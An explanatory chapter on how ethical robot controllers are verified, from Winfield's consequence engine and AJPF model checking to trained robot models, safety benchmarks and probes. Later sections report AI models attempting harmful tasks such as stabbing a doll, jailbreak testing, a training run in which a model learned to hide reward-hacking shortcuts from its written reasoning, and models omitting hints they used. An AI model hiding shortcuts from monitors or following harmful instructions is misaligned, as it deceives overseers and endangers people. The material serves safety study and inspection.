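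## Proving that a rule-based ethical controller obeys its rules

The 16-state table for the cabin robot shows that its repaired rules never contradict one another, but the robot's software might still break them. A programmer could have put the exceptions in the wrong order, or written a controller that reads the crew's orders only between tasks. An inspector could look for such mistakes in the code or test the robot in a mock-up cabin, but could miss some. If the controller consists of written rules, a computer can check its choice in every situation that the rules distinguish.

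Proving that a robot's controller obeys its ethical rules is practical only when the ethical part is small and separate, so the first researchers to produce such proofs began with the robot's design.

### A governor that predicts consequences

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the earliest practical proposal for an ethical governor for weapons. According to Dennis and Slavkovik's *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, the governor intercepts any command involving lethal force and gathers the relevant facts in logical form. It vetoes the command if carrying it out would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet.

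A governor that can only veto actions is little use when someone is about to get hurt and none of the robot's proposed actions would help. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) addresses this by having the robot evaluate all its possible next actions, including ones that do nothing for its own task. The robot's controller lists the actions, and a simulator called a consequence engine predicts how each would affect the robot and anyone nearby. A short piece of logic then compares the predictions and steers the controller towards the acceptable actions.

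Winfield (2025) describes the simulator as containing models of the robot, its surroundings, and other people or robots, along with an exact copy of the robot's real controller. The simulator runs alongside the real controller and does not drive the robot. According to the robotics site Robohub, it specifies only what the robot should not do.

Winfield and his co-authors illustrate the logic with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions, and the engine scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

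| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

Here the actions differ in how safe they leave the person, so the robot must take the one that is least dangerous to the person, and it moves ahead and right. An ordinary safety rule against collisions would have forbidden that move. If every action left the person equally safe, the robot would choose among those that are safe for itself.

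### Rescuing one, and failing to choose between two

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck, standing in for the person, drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles but could not detect the hole. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed on a nearby laptop, so every half-second it could simulate the next ten seconds for about 30 actions.

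When the robot was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When a second robot stood in for a person, the first left its route in every run, made the second turn aside by getting in its way, and then continued to its destination. The paper does not give the number of runs for the second trial.

The third trial added a second stand-in, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. The robot saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%) and both in 3 (9%). In the other 14 runs it saved neither. The engine had no reason to prefer one over the other, so the robot tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, called this "dithering". Most of the successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier,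 and the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the second.

The rule does not require the robot to stick with a choice, so the robot could make a defensible decision every half-second and still fail over ten seconds. The same could happen to the cabin robot if two passengers blocked the aisle at opposite ends of the cabin. Checking single decisions would not reveal this, so an inspector would also need to check sequences of decisions.

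### Checking every case

The 33 runs measured how often one robot succeeded in one arena, but its program could still contain a mistake that none of them triggered. To look for such mistakes, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) uses a model checker called AJPF. It works on agent programs, which programmers write in terms of what the agent believes, wants and can do. AJPF runs the program, and whenever more than one thing could happen, it follows one possibility to the end, then backs up and tries the next.

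They first had to rewrite the consequence engine, because the original was in Python and AJPF needs Java. In the new version the engine has a list of available actions, a severity number for each kind of outcome, and an order of priority among those affected, with humans ahead of the robot. Two rules govern it. The first simulates every available action and attaches the predicted outcomes. The second filters the actions for each affected party in turn. For a party *h*, it keeps only the actions with the lowest total severity:

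keep *a* if Σ severity(outcomes of *a* for *h*) ≤ Σ severity(outcomes of *a′* for *h*), for every other action *a′*

In the hole example, the human's totals are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the engine keeps only "ahead and right". It then applies the filter for the robot, which has nothing left to remove. No gain to the robot from another action can outweigh the harm to the human.

The model checker also needed a world with a finite number of states. Dennis and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, one robot and two people. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

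They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They then tried to prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, but failed because the robot could not meet this requirement in states where the hole lay between it and the person. They replaced it with the weaker requirement that a person never falls in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. AJPF proved this for both people.

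The result for the second person was partly luck. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole blocked its path to the second. The requirement applied only when the robot had a safe path, so it did not cover these cases. The dilemma that the e-pucks had failed to resolve therefore never arose on the grid. A related tool, PRISM, calculated that the first person never fell in and that the second had about a 72% probability of falling in. These figures are very different from those of the real trials, mainly because the modelled robot could cross the whole arena in one step, which an e-puck cannot do.

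Their last test avoided this problem by removing the grid altogether. They gave the engine four unnamed actions, *a₁* to *a₄*, and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The main property, slightly simplified, was:

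□ ( selected(*a₁*) ∧ human_in_hole(*a₁*) → human_in_hole(*a₂*) ∧ human_in_hole(*a₃*) ∧ human_in_hole(*a₄*) )

The box means "always", and each term refers to what the engine believes or predicts. The formula means that the engine never selects an action that it expects to put the human in the hole unless it expects every alternative to do the same. AJPF proved this property and similar ones for the other outcomes. This result is more useful to an inspector than the one on the grid because it holds whatever the simulator predicts, and so does not depend on the shape of the room.

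### An aircraft that has to choose the least bad plan

Some of the same researchers had already applied the method to aviation. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. The program normally follows the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules that bind human pilots. If its ordinary plans run out or fail, it requests others from a route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

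The concerns have ranks, and a higher number is worse. To compare two plans, the program looks first at the gravest concern that each would violate. If those are equally grave, it counts the violations at that rank and then works down the list until it finds a difference. One of the scenarios has the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
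| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), a member of the airport staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft crossing the runway (4) |

The program turns left. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land among power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road, and the program selects the road.

Dennis and colleagues model-checked a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps approaching. The remaining plans are to turn left, which breaks that rule; to make an emergency landing, which risks hitting other aircraft and things on the ground; and to return to base, which risks a collision in the air. The program tries the left turn and, when that also fails, returns to base.

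For the proof, they let the intruder appear or vanish at any point and let any plan succeed or fail. They then proved a property for each of the four concerns. Together, these properties mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every plan not yet tried violates something at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The problem was tiny, and they left open how well the method would scale. In the journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), they claim that the program picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

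### A walking robot, and three days of computing

The e-puck study had checked a rewritten copy of the program, which behaved differently from the original. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to avoid this mismatch by writing the ethical part of a real robot's controller in a restricted style of Python that a program could translate automatically into a form AJPF accepts.

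Their ethical layer sits between the part of the robot that proposes tasks and the part that moves its limbs. A simulator scores each proposed task. If every task would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three more that would each send the robot to a point where it could intercept the person. A decision module then picks the best task. The team used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws as the code of ethics. These put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. The team chose them because they are simple and well known, but acknowledged their shortcomings.

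Two small NAO humanoids, one of them playing the human, walked around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena that contained a "dangerous" object. In one experiment, the "human" ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object and then headed there too. The robot disobeyed long enough to block the "human's" way, then obeyed. The paper describes one representative trial of each of its five experiments, so these are demonstrations and give little evidence of how often the robot would succeed.

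The proof covered only the decision module. AJPF supplied every possible result of comparing the available tasks and checked one property for each law. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and the three proofs took 43, 48 and 52 seconds. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the run after a week. One task can be better than, worse than or equal to another on each of three main measures, which gives 27 possible results per pair. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are 27³ = 19,683 results before counting anything else. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it is the main practical limit on model checking.

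Many of those results are impossible. If the first task leaves the human safer than the second, and the second safer than the third, then the third can't be safer than the first. Once the team added the assumption that comparisons were consistent, AJPF finished. The model had 1,708,076 states, and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours. Without the assumption, AJPF quickly found a case in which the robot chose no task at all. The team suggests that a monitor could check such assumptions while the robot is working and warn if the conditions for the proof no longer hold.

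The proof covers only three tasks, which Bremner and colleagues consider sufficient because the planner adds three. In the rescue experiments, however, the module chose among five, counting the two that the controller had already proposed. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF did not check this.

### Checking the cabin robot

The cabin robot is far simpler, with 16 states and three actions. The repaired rules permit or forbid each of the 48 state-action pairs.

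| Situation | States | Permitted actions | Pairs permitted | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew have ordered it to hold still | 8 | Hold still | 8 | 16 |
| No such order; evacuation with blocked aisle; passenger agrees | 1 | Guide by touch | 1 | 2 |
| No such order; evacuation with blocked aisle; passenger has not agreed | 1 | Guide by voice | 1 | 2 |
| No such order; any other situation; passenger agrees | 3 | All three | 9 | 0 |
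| No such order; any other situation; passenger has not agreed | 3 | Guide by voice, hold still | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | | **25** | **23** |

A controller picks one of three actions in each of 16 states, so there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible controllers. Only 216 of them obey the rules in every state, because the rules allow three actions in three of the states, two in another three, and one in the other ten. To check a controller, the inspector's program puts it in each state and looks up its choice in the table.

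Suppose the maker submits this one:

```
if evacuationOrdered and aisleBlocked:
    if passengerAgrees: GuideByTouch
    else: GuideByVoice
else if crewOrderHold: HoldStill
else: GuideByVoice
```

It looks sensible, and it respects every refusal. But the program never reaches the line about the crew's order while the robot is clearing an aisle. The check finds exactly two forbidden choices:

| Evacuation | Aisle blocked | Passenger agrees | Crew order to hold | Controller's choice | Required |
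|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guide by touch | Hold still |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Guide by voice | Hold still |

The maker can fix both failures by moving the check for the crew's order to the top. Ordinary testing could easily have missed them. A tester who tried four of the 16 states at random would miss both 55% of the time, and an evacuation drill in which the crew never told the robot to stop would never reveal them.

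This check treats each decision separately. To cover an order that arrives during an action, the model would have to include time and the action in progress, which would make it larger but still much smaller than the model of the NAO.

### What the proof leaves out

Each of these proofs shows that a controller with certain beliefs will make a certain choice. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. Fisher, a computer scientist who co-wrote several of these papers, said similarly in a talk that the method verifies what a system tries to do, and why, but not what it does. Such a proof can be valid even if the beliefs, the predictions and the rules are all wrong.

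If a passenger who is blocking the aisle in an evacuation says "no, thanks" and the speech recogniser picks up only "thanks", the controller wrongly records that she has agreed. The repaired rules then require the robot to take her arm.

Dennis and Slavkovik observe that work on machine ethics nearly always assumes that the robot has accurate and sometimes subtle information about its situation, and that Arkin was unusual in stating this assumption. The experiments relied on the same assumption, since both the e-pucks and the NAOs got everyone's position from external tracking cameras. When Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote *Machine Ethics*, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. They considered it difficult to perceive risk and context accurately even in those settings.

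Engineers can test the speech recogniser separately and measure its error rate, but they can't prove that it will understand every passenger. The maker can choose which mistakes the robot makes more often. If the robot treats a doubtful answer as a refusal, it will seize fewer unwilling people, but it will only talk to some who wanted physical support.

The NAO's simulator misjudged how long the robot would take to walk to the interception point. The rescue still worked because the robot reconsidered its plan about once a second. The team had also left a margin by treating anything within 1.5 metres of the object as too close, although the danger began at 1 metre. In one experiment, they added a rule that favoured interception points the robot would reach early.

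Margins like these help with small errors in timing, but not with the limitation that Dennis and colleagues found in their own engine. It looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless action now will leave only harmful ones later. The cabin robot might correctly predict that a passenger will follow it to the rear exit, but not that the crew are about to close that exit.

Simulation and physical trials can provide some of the missing evidence. In work on certifying unmanned aircraft, Fisher, Jump and their co-authors combined formal verification of the aircraft's decisions with flight simulation.

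A controller can provably obey rules that are wrong, and the aircraft paper accidentally contains an example. In its text, where higher numbers are worse, damage to the aircraft itself has rank 1 and a collision with a manned aircraft has rank 4. The program listing for the brake failure reverses these numbers. The aircraft turned left as intended, so this is presumably an error in the listing. But if a controller used the printed numbers and still treated higher ones as worse, it would go straight on into the manned aircraft, because that plan would violate only a concern of rank 1. A model checker would still confirm that the controller had followed its policy.

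A rule that everybody approved can still turn out badly, and this kind of mistake is hard to notice. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that eliciting values from stakeholders does not guarantee that an ethical machine is correct, since some dilemmas have no agreed answer. They ask other researchers to help find a more systematic way to decide what properties such a machine should have.

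A proof applies only to the code the inspector examined. Showing that the robot is running that code requires a different kind of evidence.

### Different evidence for different layers

Since no single method covers all of this, a regulator needs a way to decide which evidence to demand for which part of the robot. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles continuous physical control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit instructions in normal situations. The principles layer takes over in situations that the rules did not anticipate, and may decide to break a rule. Applied to the cabin robot, the division might look like this:

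| Layer | In the cabin robot | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keeping its balance, limiting the force of its grip | Physical tests, simulation, mathematical proofs about the control system |
| Rules | The three rules about touch, crew orders and evacuation | Model checking, automatic analysis of the code, monitoring in service |
| Principles | What to do if, say, the passenger blocking the aisle is unconscious | Model checking of the program that weighs the principles |

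The principles layer has the fewest methods for checking it. Fisher and colleagues found a few proposals for verifying it formally and none for testing it. A cautious maker could leave this layer out and have the robot stop and call the crew whenever its rules don't fit the situation. This robot would be much easier to certify, but in an evacuation it may become an obstacle while it waits for instructions.

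The framework also requires regulators to write more precise rules. Most existing standards are written for people who will interpret them sensibly, and no software can reliably turn them into properties that a model checker could use. Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state what the system must do, what it must never do, and how busy it will be. Their example for the last point is an automated air traffic controller that prevents every conflict by grounding all the aircraft. The cabin robot's repaired rules have the same loophole, because a controller that always holds still obeys them in 14 of the 16 states and never helps anyone. The regulator would have to add a minimum level of service, such as a response to every request for help within a minute.

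When a machine takes over a person's job, they suggest starting with what the person must show to get a licence, then listing the abilities that no examiner tests because everybody has them. For example, a pilot would notice if a wing fell off, although no regulation tells pilots to keep checking. Nobody needs to tell flight attendants not to lead one passenger over another who has fallen in the aisle. But none of the cabin robot's three rules forbids this, and the 48-pair check would not reveal the omission.

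Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out" and present the framework as a roadmap. The framework seems a sound way to organise an application for approval, mainly because it would stop a maker from offering a proof about the rules as evidence about the sensors.

### Learned governors and cheaper proofs

Hand-written rules deal badly with situations that nobody described in advance, so some researchers combine them with trained models. They call such systems neuro-symbolic, because they join a neural network to explicit logic. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control in Autonomous* Robotic Manipulation (2026), Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present one for a robot arm. A small language model reads a description of the proposed task and estimates the probability *p* that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a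 risk score:

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*u* + 0.2*v*

Here *u* is the model's uncertainty and *v* is the variance of its output probabilities. If *R* reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The last term is odd because the variance is greatest when the model is most confident, so the term adds a little to the score even when the model classifies a task as safe with high confidence.

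An inspector could easily prove that the arm always stops when *R* reaches the threshold, but the proof would give little assurance because *R* can be wrong. The model classified 2,039 of 2,782 test descriptions correctly, or 73%. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones as acceptable, which is almost a third. The test used written descriptions of everyday conduct, so it didn't measure how well a robot would recognise such conduct through its cameras. The paper reports no formal proof of the governor. A system like this may be useful as an extra precaution, but it leaves the hardest part, judging whether conduct is acceptable, to a trained model, and model checking can't establish whether those judgments are right. A rule-based governor around a trained controller, by contrast, keeps the rules readable.

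The other recent change is that formal proofs are taking less work to produce. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, a well-known early success, took experts about 20 person-years. Large language models are now reducing that effort, as Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in October 2026 in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. An inspector would not have to trust an AI that wrote a formal proof, because a separate program can check every step.

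AI-written proofs could remove two weaknesses in the robot studies. Bremner and colleagues had no tool that worked directly on Python, so they checked a model of their decision module and recommended developing such a tool. If an AI can write proofs about the code itself, nobody has to translate the code into a model, so there are no translation errors. Mathematical proof can also avoid the state explosion. A general proof that the module always picks the best task would cover any number of tasks, whereas AJPF took about three days to check each property for three tasks.

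A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and that is easier to write for ordinary software faults than for ethical ones. Programmers already share a definition of a memory error, but nobody has a comparable definition of a passenger's agreement. Someone would have to write one before an AI could prove anything about that agreement.

The inspector would also have to read the exact statement the AI had proved. "The robot never touches a passenger whose recorded answer is no" sounds like rule 1 but is weaker, because it allows the robot to touch a passenger who has not answered.

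## Inspecting robots whose behaviour comes from training

The proofs about the consequence engine and the NAO's decision module were possible because people had written the ethical rules down. A company building the cabin robot today would more likely start with a general-purpose model trained on text, images and recordings of robots at work, since such a model can already follow spoken requests and find its way around clutter. It could still write "do not touch a passenger who has not agreed" somewhere in the system, but an inspector would have to find out how that sentence affects the robot's behaviour.

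### From a spoken request to a moving arm

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides control of a robot between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks to people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress. It hands each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Together they can complete tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

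Suppose a passenger asks the cabin robot for help getting to the lavatory. The reasoning model might produce a plan to go to row 14, help her stand and walk with her to the rear. To help her stand, the action model would use camera images of her to generate joint movements like those that worked in similar scenes during training. If most people in the recordings stood up with a robot's hand under their elbow, this robot would probably put a hand under hers, and it could do so without either model checking whether she wants to be held.

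This division makes inspection harder because a limit in one model does not apply to the other. Even if the reasoning model never outputs an instruction to touch the passenger, the action model could take her arm when instructed only to help her stand.

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google announced in November 2026, keeps the two-part design but runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Running on cloud servers delays every command, and a robot in flight would also depend on the aircraft's internet connection. Google makes a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself, which would suit a cabin better.

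### Where the ethical limits sit

The easiest limits to read are written instructions that the developer gives the model with each request. Robotics researchers call a set of these instructions a constitution. An inspector can read a constitution as easily as the cabin robot's three rules. But the model takes the instructions into account as part of its input text, and its weights determine how much difference they make, whereas a computer executes the rules in an ordinary program.

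*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) tests an instruction of this kind. The researchers added Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, to every prompt for models that plan how hard a robot should push or pull. If a model predicted that it might break this law, it had to set the force to zero and stop. The instruction reduced harmful plans, but it also blocked useful tasks that needed force. A cabin robot with the same instruction might fail to steady a passenger who was about to fall.

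Developers also train limits into the model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes additional training of the reasoning model on questions and answers about physical safety. Such training changes many weights slightly, and each weight also contributes to unrelated abilities, such as recognising a sleeve or understanding Portuguese. An inspector therefore could not tell from the weights whether the training had worked.

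A third option is a filter that checks incoming requests or outgoing actions. ER 2 acts partly as a filter, since it can refuse to pass an unsafe step to the action model. But ER 2 is itself a trained model, so inspecting it presents the same difficulty as inspecting the robot. Ordinary collision-avoidance software, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes as a lower layer of protection, is easier to examine but has no information about who has agreed to what.

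| Place of the limit | Rule 1 in the cabin robot | What an inspector can read | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | "Do not touch a passenger who has not agreed" | The sentence | Whether the model follows it |
| Training | Recorded scenes in which the robot backs away after a refusal | The scenes | What the model learned from them |
| Trained filter | A second model that judges each proposed touch | The filter's own training examples | Which touches it will miss |

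Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover, and does not present any of them as sufficient. The document also describes how the models stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a regulator could not treat it as a certified control.

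Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. This feature would also be wrong for an aircraft cabin. Somebody is always near the aisle while passengers are on board, so the robot would stand still for the whole flight.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind uses a series of benchmarks named after Asimov to test whether its models recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark. Its questions use text and images, and some draw on hospital reports of real injuries. A model judges whether something is safe or desirable, and its score is the share of its judgements that match people's.

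The same paper uses the benchmark to improve constitutions. A program drafts rules and amends them, which raised one constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. This resembles adding "unless" clauses to the SLEEC rules, and an inspector could read every amendment. The improved constitution still led to judgements that disagreed with people's about one time in five. Because the amendments are chosen for their effect on the score, the inspector would also want to test the constitution on new questions before believing the improvement.

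Later versions moved closer to what a robot does:

- ASIMOV-2.0, from 2025, added video, a wider range of rare injuries and questions about a robot's physical limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, give the examples of a box that is too heavy to lift and a hot coffee that nobody should hand to a child.
- ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe steps, predicts that a task is impossible and asks a person for help when unsure.
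- ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, contains 1,500 prompts that try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous.

Press accounts give different results for the newest test. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8% when the system includes Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, and 73.5% for ER 2. KV.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports 99.5% and 82%, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also reports 99.5% for Argon. The figures may come from different measures or different parts of the test. If each rate covered all 1,500 prompts, Argon would have failed about 18 times at the lower rate and 7 or 8 times at the higher one, and ER 2 between 270 and 400 times.

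By either account, Argon is much harder to trick. An inspector would still have to establish which model makes the decisions in the robot submitted for approval. According to KV.by, Argon helped to train Gemini Robotics 2.5 and run its simulations. If Argon stayed in the laboratory, an inspector could learn little from its good score about the model on the aircraft.

Google also reported that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completed 33% more tasks safely near obstacles and 43% more near people, according to KV.by. Both gains are over an unstated baseline. If the percentages are relative, a 43% rise could take a robot from 20 safe completions in 100 to about 29, or from 65 to about 93, and a regulator would treat those two robots very differently.

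For the cabin robot, the bigger limitation is that the ASIMOV questions are mainly about physical injury. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* also reports that Google trained the new model to notice people, babies and pets, and hazards such as fire and chemicals. A robot could notice all of these and avoid injuring anyone, yet still take the arm of a passenger who had just said no, because a light hold causes no injury. Other safety results for these models concern language. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for ER 2 reports that the model follows the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but those policies restrict what a model writes, such as hate speech, and don't cover whom a robot touches.

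A robot that correctly answers questions about a scene can still behave badly in it. *IS-Bench* evaluates household robots in 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 safety risks, and checks whether they take precautions in the right order while they work. It criticises earlier tests for looking mainly at how a task ended and ignoring unsafe steps along the way. A test that examined only the end of an encounter would pass the cabin robot even if it seized a passenger's arm, let go when she protested and then guided her politely by voice.

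### Asking a robot to do something wrong

A 2025 study by Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested language models meant to control robots for a wider range of wrongs. The researchers looked for discrimination and gave the models explicit and implied instructions involving physical harm, abuse or unlawful behaviour. Lindahl (2025) reported for Carnegie Mellon University that every model failed. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. This matters particularly on an aircraft, where a robot tidying the aisle might well be told to move somebody's cane.

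King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that researchers concluded a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in sensitive settings such as care and industry. They also called for independent safety certification, as in aviation and medicine. They tested what models would approve, not how physical robots behaved around people. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, so its failure rates should not be applied to current models.

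Newer models have the same weakness, though. In September 2026 the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled a pair of real robot arms. The researchers asked each model 20 times to do each of five things a safe robot should refuse, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a screwdriver into a toaster, for 300 trials in total. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to stab the doll all 20 times. On the other four tasks, it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went ahead in 158 of 160 trials combined.

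| Model | Refusals on safety grounds, out of 100 | Harmful tasks attempted | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

MolmoAct2 was the least skilful, though an inspector who looked only at the last column would rate it the safest. It is an action model that cannot refuse in words, as Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out, so its failures cannot be read as decisions to behave well. A more dexterous version might complete far more of the same tasks, so an approval based on the number of harmful acts could stop being valid after the next upgrade.

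RoboHarm used only five scenes and one wording per task. The doll request was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so it is unclear which of these made Claude refuse. The difference would matter in an aircraft cabin, where the harmful requests a robot is likely to receive sound harmless. For example, a husband might ask the robot to help his wife back to her seat after she has said she wants to stand.

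Robocurve's follow-up in November showed that refusals also depend on what the robot sees. With five models and unaltered camera images, the robots attempted 81 of 300 harmful tasks (27%). When the researchers blurred the images, the figure rose to 263 (88%), according to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). A smeared lens or a cabin darkened for the night could also make a scene hard to see.

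### Training records and probes

An inspector with access to the maker's files can start with the training data. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* offers some evidence about where to look in Google's models. It traces most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to two stages of training: pretraining on a very large body of data, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chosen examples. Later training by reward contributed little. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

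No inspector could read everything used in pretraining. Reviewing the fine-tuning examples is more realistic, and those used to adapt a model to a particular robot may be few enough to watch in full. Parada reports that Google's on-device model usually needs fewer than 200 examples to learn to control a new two-armed robot. For the cabin robot, the inspector could count how many recordings show someone refusing by gesture, how many show a passenger changing her mind, and how many take place in an aisle.

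Such a count is most useful when it is zero. If no recording shows a passenger pulling away, the maker has little reason to expect the robot to handle it, and the inspector can ask for more training or a specific test. A large count is weaker evidence that it will, because the robot may have learned something else that the recordings had in common. If every actor who refused help also folded her arms, the robot might respond to folded arms and ignore the word "no".

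A probe can help to detect this kind of mistake. It is a small statistical model that researchers train to read one fact from the numbers passing through a larger model. To build one for refusals, they would show the cabin robot many scenes, label each one as a refusal or not, and record the robot's internal activity as a list of numbers *h*. They would then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

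*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for refusals and negative otherwise. Finally, they would try the probe on new scenes, including refusals with open arms and folded arms without a refusal. If the probe failed on these, the robot might be tracking posture.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present inside the robot. The robot could register a refusal without this affecting what it does. To find out, the researchers would have to alter only the part of *h* that carries the refusal and see whether the robot still reached for the passenger's arm. The result would be useful evidence about the scenes they tried, but much weaker than a proof over all 16 states.

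Developers already use probes to monitor chatbots and software agents. Google lists them among Argon's safeguards, alongside filters and programs that read the model's reasoning, according to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is also investigating ways to monitor internal activity because visible reasoning has become less reliable.

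### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* includes thinking about safety before acting among its safeguards. This reasoning differs from the log of an ordinary program, in which a programmer has tied each entry to a particular event. The model generates the text, and training can change the text without changing the behaviour. An inspector could therefore be wrongly reassured by finding "she said no, so I will give directions instead" in the cabin robot's records.

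During training, models sometimes discover shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, Google had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The proportion of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

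If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not release the resulting model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

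The maker of the cabin robot could easily repeat the mistake by penalising any reasoning that mentions touching a reluctant passenger. The robot may then learn to leave her alone, or it may learn to take her arm while writing "assisting passenger to seat" in its reasoning. An inspector should therefore ask which parts of the training process had access to the reasoning, and whether anything rewarded or penalised it. Google avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, and a regulator could require the same of a robot maker.

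Models can also leave things out when no such accident has happened. In an April 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Those models are old now, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

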